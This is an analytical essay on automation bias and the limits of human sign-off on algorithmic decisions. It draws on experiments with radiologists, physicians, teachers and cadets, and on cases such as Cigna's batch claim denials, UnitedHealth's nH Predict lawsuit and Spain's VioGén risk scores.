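Suppose the benefits agency buys new software that gets 3% of claims wrong instead of 5%. Its caseworkers soon notice that they rarely find anything, and their catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. The number of errors that slip past them is N × e(1 − c):

| | Errors by the system | Catch rate | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 10,000 × 5% = 500 | 60% | 500 × 0.4 = **200** |
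| New software | 10,000 × 3% = 300 | 20% | 300 × 0.8 = **240** |

The software now makes two-fifths fewer mistakes, but more mistakes reach claimants because caseworkers catch a smaller share of them. Caseworkers would have to keep catching more than a third of the software's mistakes to let through fewer than before.

The agency's total number of errors may still fall. If the caseworkers' false override rate also drops, from 2% to 0.5%, they add about 49 errors instead of 190, and the total falls from 390 to 289. But the new software would have made only 300 errors without review, so review now prevents only about 11 errors on balance.

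The fall from 60% to 20% is an assumption. Some decline is likely given the laboratory results, but an agency can't work out from them how large its own decline would be.

### Effort, time and caseload

Approving an output usually takes one click, while correcting it takes more. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether that difference matters. They asked 2,784 online participants to check ten greenhouse gas figures, each attributed to an AI, against tables from company reports. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one. The researchers had written the "AI" figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

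Participants who had to type a correction marked fewer figures as wrong. They let more errors stand, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy did not suffer. The extra work seems to have made them less willing to object but no worse at judging the figures. A caseworker who has to write a justification and get a supervisor to approve it has a stronger reason not to object than someone who only has to type a number, which takes seconds.

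Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. The bonus was only £0.75, so this is weak evidence about whether money helps, but participants would have missed some errors whatever the incentive. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. Someone who does not know a rule cannot notice that an output breaks it, and this is a lack of knowledge rather than automation bias.

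Reviewers also accept more wrong outputs when they are short of time. Rastogi and colleagues found in 2022 that people stay closer to an AI's suggestion when they have less time to decide. A heavy caseload can lower the share of errors caught even without any psychological effect. If a full check takes five minutes and a caseworker has an average of one minute per claim, she can check one claim in five. Suppose she catches 60% of the errors in the claims she checks and approves the other claims unread. Unless she is good at picking out suspicious claims, she catches 0.2 × 60%, or 12%, of all errors.

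In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that such conditions turn acceptance into a habit. In his own research, getting direct answers from a system led people to rely on it more over time, and they later missed even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so it supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence of its size.

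### What the reviewer sees first

Seeing the system's answer before the evidence may influence how a reviewer interprets that evidence. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less often than those who saw its findings from the start, whether the AI was right or wrong. Forming a view first apparently made the radiologists more independent, but not necessarily better at telling good advice from bad.

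The order of cases may also matter, but the results conflict. In a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. Beck and colleagues expected a similar effect, but making the first three AI figures either all right or all wrong had no meaningful effect on how participants handled the next seven. Three cases may have been too few to form an impression, or participants may have judged each table separately.

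### Unequal blame

A reviewer who wrongly overrides a system makes the mistake alone, but if she approves a wrong output, the software, its supplier and the manager who bought it have also contributed to the mistake. Aviation Today's account of the flight-simulator research compares this with social loafing, people's tendency to put in less effort when they share a task.

Concern about how others will judge them can also lead reviewers to accept wrong outputs. In 2021 Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended the standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, they did not judge the doctor more favourably for rejecting the advice and giving standard care. These were lay opinions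 about an invented case, and real courts may decide differently, but a doctor who fears a lawsuit will care what jurors might think.

The effect on a cautious reviewer is easy to calculate. Let p be her estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, A the blame she expects for approving a wrong output, and O the blame for overriding a correct one. Overriding is the safer choice for her only if pA is greater than (1 − p)O, which means:

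**p > O / (A + O)**

Suppose a caseworker wants to minimize the blame she can expect for her decisions. If wrongly overriding an output and wrongly approving one bring equal blame, she should override whenever she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame, she should override only when she is more than 80% sure that the output is wrong. She will therefore approve a refusal that she is 70% sure is wrong, even if she has read the file carefully and does not trust the software at all. An observer who saw only her approvals would probably attribute them to automation bias.

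### Skills that fall out of use

A reviewer who can no longer work out the answer herself has little chance of spotting a wrong one. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, which is losing an ability, from never-skilling, which is never acquiring it because a learner leaves the work to AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes an American survey in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

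The best-known evidence that this happens comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for growths that may turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. They compared 1,443 procedures in which doctors worked without it. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of the procedures from the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% of those from the three months after. The patients differed between the two periods, which could explain some of the fall.

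A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same thing. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted the procedures in which a doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

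| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its baseline, after adjustment for differences between patients.

Both results can be true. The Polish doctors were still using the AI in other procedures when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have lost a habit of careful searching more than a skill. An organisation that uses AI every day would still face this loss, because its staff would never have a period without the AI.

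The Norwegian trial's results for experienced doctors fit anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a growth, so they don't rule out a real loss either. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall, but its results also fit a fall as small as 11%, so the two ranges overlap. A study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline over three years, though doctors' ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden one. Deskilling is therefore a plausible risk, but it has not yet been firmly established.

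Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* summarises an Anthropic experiment on learners, in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the rest, and struggled particularly with questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer needs most.

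### Distrust and selective trust

People do not always defer to a model. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well business students would perform, and let them choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Participants who had watched the model work, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. A reviewer with this aversion would probably catch more wrong outputs but also override more correct ones.

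Scepticism can still help reviewers. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants who had expressed more negative views of AI a week earlier were more accurate because they let fewer errors through. However, four of the seven figures that counted towards their scores were wrong. Suspicion helps when most outputs are wrong, but the same people might have done worse than more trusting participants if the system had been right 95% of the time.

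Reviewers may also trust a system only when it tells them what they already believe. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) calls this selective adherence. It reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. None of the experiments gave evidence that people followed the algorithm more than the expert. In the second, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, regardless of its source.

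The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show this pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. They may be right, and it is still reasonable to suspect selective adherence among officials, but this study provides no experimental support for it.

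If reviewers correct fewer of the errors that fit their expectations about a group, an average catch rate will hide it. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 100 minority households and 100 majority households. Reviewers correct 10 of the minority refusals, which fit their expectations, and 40 of the majority refusals. Their overall catch rate is 25%, which doesn't show that review has introduced a disparity, leaving 90 minority households without money compared with 60 majority households.

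### When deference is reasonable

Following a system that is usually right is often sensible, even when something looks odd. Suppose the software gets 5% of 10,000 claims wrong, and a warning sign, such as an unusual employer's letter, appears in 80% of the claims it gets wrong and 10% of those it gets right. The sign then appears in 400 claims the software got wrong and 950 it got right, so the software is still correct on about 70% of the odd-looking claims. A caseworker who overrode it on the sign alone would add more errors than she removed, but the sign does give her a good reason to look further before deciding whether to disagree.

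A payslip that shows $900 when the software has recorded $1,900 almost proves that the software is wrong. Similarly, the participants in the flight simulator knew that the gauges were always right, so a reading that contradicted the aid proved the aid wrong. If they saw the gauge, their decision to follow the aid's instruction anyway is hard to defend.

The human-factors researcher Neville Moray argued that an operator who seldom checks a reliable system may be dividing her attention well, and that even an ideal operator will miss some failures as a result. On this view, a missed error proves complacency only if the person checked less often than the error rate, the stakes and her other duties warranted. Few of the experiments described here define how often people should have checked, so they give stronger evidence that people miss errors than that people are irrational to miss them.

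Even sensible deference can defeat the purpose of a review. If a caseworker has one minute per claim, the system is nearly always right and her supervisor questions every override, she may be acting reasonably when she approves everything. The agency is then at fault, because it set those conditions and told claimants that someone checks their cases. If the software judges claims better than she could with the same file and enough time, she is right to defer, but the agency can no longer justify her review by the errors she catches.

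## How well trained professionals catch a system's errors

Many participants in the experiments on deference were students or paid online participants doing unfamiliar tasks. Radiologists and loan officers have years of practice, so they might notice more errors. To test this, researchers give professionals their usual kind of work along with advice that is wrong in certain cases. In most of these trials the researchers planted the errors themselves, so they know which advice a careful reviewer should have rejected.

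### Radiologists and false suggestions

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

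| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy from correct to wrong suggestions may overstate the harm compared with having no AI, because correct suggestions could have raised accuracy.

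*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, had nine radiologists check the same 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI help. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the AI's marks. Among moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%.

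Each of those percentages is based on only 30 readings, so the study can't show that experts are immune. The task may also have made the errors easier to dismiss, because a false alarm points to one spot that a reader can inspect, whereas a BI-RADS rating sums up a whole image.

### Physicians trained to question AI

The EU's AI Act relies partly on training to make oversight work. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers.

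Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional sources as well as recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model. One group of 22 had the model's unmodified recommendations, while for the other 22 the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but serious, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

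Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. The gap was 11.6 points before statistical adjustment and 14.0 points after it (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

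These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the second group were sound. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was twice the average gap. Physicians in the second group would then have put the right diagnosis first in roughly 54% to 62% of the flawed cases, depending on whether the adjusted gap is used. Some of those correct diagnoses probably came from physicians who never saw the error, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

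The trial doesn't show that the training was useless, because every participant had taken a course and an untrained group might have done worse. It also doesn't show that the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT, because both groups had access to it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a nudge could help physicians trained to use AI match their scrutiny to the quality of its advice.

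### An AI that gets steadily worse

A system can also fail after working well for months, for instance when a software update breaks it or the mix of patients changes. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated such a decline. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were more experienced doctors.

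Participants listened to 40 recordings of heartbeats and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that 9 of the first 10 were right, then 6 of the next 10, then 5, and finally none. In the last block, the sound wave on the screen also came from a different recording than the one playing, which gave participants another clue that something had broken.

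Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the heartbeat before seeing the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Researchers call this second procedure cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the case before they see the system's answer.

Participants were 81% accurate in the first block, below the AI's 90%, and their accuracy fell to 58% in the last block. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% they would have caught by tossing a coin.

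Cognitive forcing did not help. In the last block, the group that had to judge the heartbeats before seeing the AI's recommendation ended up with 52% correct, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. The forcing group's initial answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, but some members then gave up correct answers because the AI disagreed.

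Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who had heard about the 96% accuracy took the growing disagreement as a sign that they themselves were making mistakes. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

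The trial had only 24 people in each group and 10 recordings in each block, so it is better evidence that cognitive forcing failed to help than that it does harm. Other research suggests that reviewers defer less to an AI when they form their own opinion first. The veterinary radiologists described earlier agreed with an AI less often if they recorded their own findings first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study, with nearly 800 participants, of an AI dermatology tool. Clinicians in that study deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first. An initial opinion may protect a reviewer only if she is confident enough to keep it.

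The heart-sound task also left out much of what doctors use, since participants had no patient to examine and no other test results. The AI went from excellent to useless within 40 recordings. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could account for some of the decline, and nobody can separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from that of the wrong recommendations.

### Wrong information from any source

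Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that trials of this kind measure the effect of wrong information, whatever its source. A doctor who receives a false laboratory result or a bad tip from a colleague will also make more mistakes. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, one group received good advice and the other received some bad advice, so the difference between them can't show that the physicians deferred because the advice came from a machine.

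To settle this, a trial would need a group that receives the same wrong advice but believes it came from a person. If that group makes just as many errors, the "AI" label doesn't add to them. A group given no advice would show how many participants would have made the same mistake unaided.

In one experiment, researchers gave radiologists and other hospital physicians either right or wrong advice about chest X-rays, and said that it came from either an AI or a fellow radiologist. Their summary, *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, reports that wrong advice misled physicians regardless of its stated source. Those with less expertise in reading X-rays were more susceptible.

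The results for teachers were slightly different. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, and told them that either a colleague or an algorithm had marked it. The fair mark was 8 in one version, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 in the other, which made it too generous. The teachers could easily work out the fair mark from a list showing which of the five answers were correct. They then gave the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

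| Given mark of 5 | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too generous (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

With the harsh mark, the adjusted difference between the labels was 0.30 points, the 22% increase that Goulas and colleagues report. With the generous mark, the labels made no significant difference. The teachers seem to have taken strictness as a sign that the algorithm was competent. The effect appeared mainly among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those comfortable with technology, although the differences between these groups are uncertain. An organisation that chooses its keenest software users as reviewers may therefore not get its most sceptical reviewers.

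Most of the remaining error had little to do with AI. The harsh mark was 3 points from the fair one, and teachers left almost half of that gap uncorrected even when they thought a colleague had given the mark. Seeing an existing mark affected their grading much more than also being told that an algorithm had produced it. Some teachers may have had their own reasons for choosing a mark other than the "fair" one, since several commented that they take illness or learning difficulties into account.

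*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) includes the second kind of comparison. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. An AI followed every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some consultations. The AI made its errors on its own, without researchers planting them.

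When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% where it was hidden, after adjustment. So about two-thirds of the matches that look like deference would probably have happened anyway, because the same cases misled both the doctor and the AI. The remaining difference of 17 points could be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). Overall, doctors who saw the assistant's suggestions included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases, compared with 62.3% for those who didn't. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

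The objection is therefore right that the trial by Qazi and colleagues does not prove a bias specific to machines, but it does less to defend human review as a safeguard. An agency that uses human review relies on a caseworker to catch wrong outputs, and a claimant who loses benefits because the caseworker missed one is no better off if the caseworker would have believed a colleague too. One software fault can also repeat the same wrong advice across thousands of files, which a mistaken colleague could hardly do.

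### Discrimination and misleading labels

Some errors are hard to see because they appear only as a pattern across many decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's help. According to the Commission, the team had programmed the AI to be either fair or discriminatory.

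The professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it, although the fair AI reduced gender bias.

An earlier summary by the EU Policy Lab (2024) said that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", which may be compatible with the description of them as deferring to the AI. If each choice was between two applicants, someone who ignored the AI would still agree with it about half the time, only slightly less than 55%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that overseers failed to tell fair advice from biased advice than that they trusted the AI too much.

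They would have found it difficult to do otherwise. Suppose that a system compares 100 pairs of equally qualified applicants, each with one man and one woman, and recommends the man in 70 of them. Each of those 70 recommendations is defensible on its own, because the man is as good a choice as the woman. A manager who sees only five of the pairs has almost no way to detect the bias, while an auditor who sees all 100 would notice it at once.

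*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians recruited online would learn to spot a bad system from the results of their decisions. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately.

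The physicians gave the drug more often to patients labeled "highly sensitive", and they generally kept trusting the classification. In the second experiment the drug didn't help any patient, and the physicians didn't notice that either.

Acting on a label can make it look correct. Suppose a physician treats 24 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, but only 18 of the 30 others. On average she will see:

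- **highly sensitive:** 24 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.2 = 18 recoveries
- **barely sensitive:** 18 × 0.7 + 12 × 0.2 = 15 recoveries

The first group seems to do better only because she treated more of it. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare recovery rates among treated patients only.

Vinas and colleagues invented the disease so that nobody could rely on existing knowledge. Real doctors know something about the illnesses they treat and might doubt a label that makes no medical sense. But they rarely learn the outcome within seconds, and often never learn it.

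### Identifying aircraft

Much of the evidence on military decisions comes from people with no experience of making them. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents identified aircraft using advice from an AI or a human analyst, and the advice could be right or wrong. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as highly competent or less so.

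People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introductory course could make reviewers worse by moving them from suspicion to overconfidence. But the survey compared different people at one point in time and did not train anyone.

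In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, this time with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet made an identification, received advice and could then change the answer. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, the cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. Horowitz and Kahn had defended their original choice of participants by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do the task differently, and these results give some reason to doubt that.

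The researchers think military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. The cadets also took part in May 2025, at least about two years after the public did, and many people became more familiar with AI in between. A cadet answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit is also in a very different situation from an officer with an unidentified aircraft approaching.

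Operators can cause deaths by trusting a system too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, in which the Patriot missile system misidentified aircraft and its crews worked under practices that favoured its automated settings. Kahn and colleagues give the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 as an example of too little trust. On their account, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

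### Catch rates in trials and in daily work

The catch rates in these trials range from about 20% for inexperienced radiologists to about 65% for the better group in the heart-sound experiment. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a study with mostly nurses, falls in between. Its participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted them less on average than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement. No single catch rate applies to all professionals, and an agency can't use a figure from a trial in another field.

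Fewer trials clearly report false overrides. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* examined decisions about Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, they reached the right diagnosis roughly a third of the time, judging from the published counts. If the reviewers at the benefits agency wrongly overrode 16% of the system's 9,500 correct outputs, they would add 1,520 errors to the system's original 500. Caseworkers would probably do so less often, because payslips are easier to interpret than the lining of the gullet. But trials that only plant errors and count how many reviewers catch do not measure the errors that reviewers add.

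Errors were also far more common in these trials than in most working systems. The AI was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms, in half of the cases given to the second group in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, and in half of the heart recordings. The teachers saw only wrong marks. Researchers do this because rare errors make catch rates expensive to measure. To estimate a catch rate c to within d either way, with 95% confidence, they need about this many wrong outputs:

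**n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / d²**

Estimating a catch rate of around 30% with a margin of 10 points requires about 81 system errors. To see that many, reviewers would have to handle about 160 claims if the system were wrong in half of them, about 1,600 at the agency's 5% error rate, and about 8,100 at 1%.

The laboratory work on rare targets suggests that reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors in daily work than in a trial where errors are more common. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than a system's own, because a researcher can plant them in cases that any competent doctor would get right. A system's own errors often occur in cases that also confuse people, as they did in the Spanish consultations.

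Other differences could favour daily practice. A doctor who is unsure about a real patient can order another test, ask a colleague or wait a day, which most of the trials did not allow. She may also look harder when a patient could die than when she is rating a recording for a researcher. But she will have less time and more interruptions, and a year with a reliable system will give her far more reason to trust it than seeing it read ten mammograms correctly. None of these trials measured the combined effect of these differences.

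## What human sign-off amounts to in systems in use

An organisation that uses a system every day rarely knows which outputs are wrong, unlike researchers who plant errors in trials. It usually has only a log of how long each approval took and how often staff changed the output. Much of the public argument about human review is based on those two figures.

### What approval logs can show

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change. With e for the system's error rate, c for the catch rate and f for the false override rate, as before:

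**override rate = ec + (1 − e)f**

The first term counts corrections and the second counts false overrides. Dividing the first term by their sum gives the share of overrides that were right.

Overrides can be rare, as DLA Piper noted, because a system is good or because reviewers trust it too much. Suppose two benefits offices each handle 10,000 claims, and caseworkers at both change 100 outputs:

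| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors that caseworkers correct | 80 | 80 |
| Correct outputs that they wrongly change | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 80% | 80% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 8% |
| Errors after review | 40 | 940 |

The offices look identical on both measures of overrides, but claimants at Office B face more than 20 times as many errors. The extra errors are among the claims that caseworkers approved. If an auditor independently re-decided 200 randomly chosen approved claims at each office, she would expect to find about 19 mistakes at Office B and probably none at Office A.

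An organisation can also have some staff decide cases without seeing the system's output, to learn how often they would have agreed with it anyway. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. They also suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay constant, and whether reviewers take longer over more complex work. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people work to meet it. For example, a caseworker who knows that her manager tracks review times can leave a file open after she has finished reading it.

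Review time is better for detecting a review done in name only than for confirming a real one. Nobody can read a patient's file in one second, but a file may stay open for ten minutes without anyone reading it.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, a large American health insurer, uses a system called PXDX to check whether the test or treatment on a claim is on the company's list of those accepted for the diagnosis. The software flags mismatches, and company doctors sign the denials in batches. According to internal documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

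At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials without opening patients' files. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews never deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. It did not respond to detailed questions about the number of denials.

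These figures are strong evidence that doctors did not weigh individual cases, but they don't show how many denials were wrong. Most denials based on a fixed list could still be correct. Appeals would reveal little about the error rate, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 blood test Cigna refused to cover, lost his first appeal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled that it had been necessary.

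Fast sign-off also made it worthwhile to deny smaller claims. Former executives said that having a nurse and a doctor process a denial in the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated that this would add more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, which is less than an ordinary review can cost.

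### UnitedHealth's disputed reversal rate

The "90% error rate" that commentators often conflate with Cigna's 1.2 seconds comes from a lawsuit against another American insurer, UnitedHealth, over a different tool. That tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, the Estate of Gene B. Lokken and other plaintiffs (2024) allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to end coverage, and that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and punished those who deviated.

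The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that the plaintiffs say are overturned. They make this claim "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but have not yet proved it. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that number comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance.

Even if both numbers were right, they would not give the error rate. Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. Nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800, so the total number of wrong denials could be anything from 180 to 99,980. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for denials as a whole. An overturned denial also shows that the insurer's decision was wrong, but the tool's forecast may still have been right.

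UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only physicians deny coverage, after considering each patient individually and without relying on nH Predict. According to the company, the nurses and therapists who coordinate care may approve coverage but not deny it. They use the tool to plan patients' discharge and to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs care. Even if this is accurate, the tool's forecast could affect when a physician first considers ending coverage. Comparing the dates coverage ended with the dates the tool predicted would show how closely they match, but a good forecast would often match even if physicians ignored it.

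A judge dismissed most of the lawsuit in February 2025 but let two contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce a wide range of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The parties were still arguing about UnitedHealth's defences in August, as the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows.

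### Risk scores in Spain

Police in most of Spain use VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack a woman again. An officer interviews her, gathers other evidence and answers 35 questions, and the software scores her risk from negligible to extreme. The score determines how much protection she gets. Officers can raise it if they see more danger, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Officials gave about the same figure ten years later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

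Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) argues that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation. The audit also cites research suggesting that officers question the score less when their workload rises, and in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. The 95% acceptance rate is consistent with this account, but officers might also accept most scores because they answered the questions themselves and the result matches their impression.

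The New York Times examined judicial reports that gave the VioGén scores of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. Of these women, 55 had scores of negligible or low. In one case from 2016, a judge cited the score when refusing a restraining order, and the woman's husband killed her about a month later. The judge was supposed to be a further check on the system but relied on the same score as the police.

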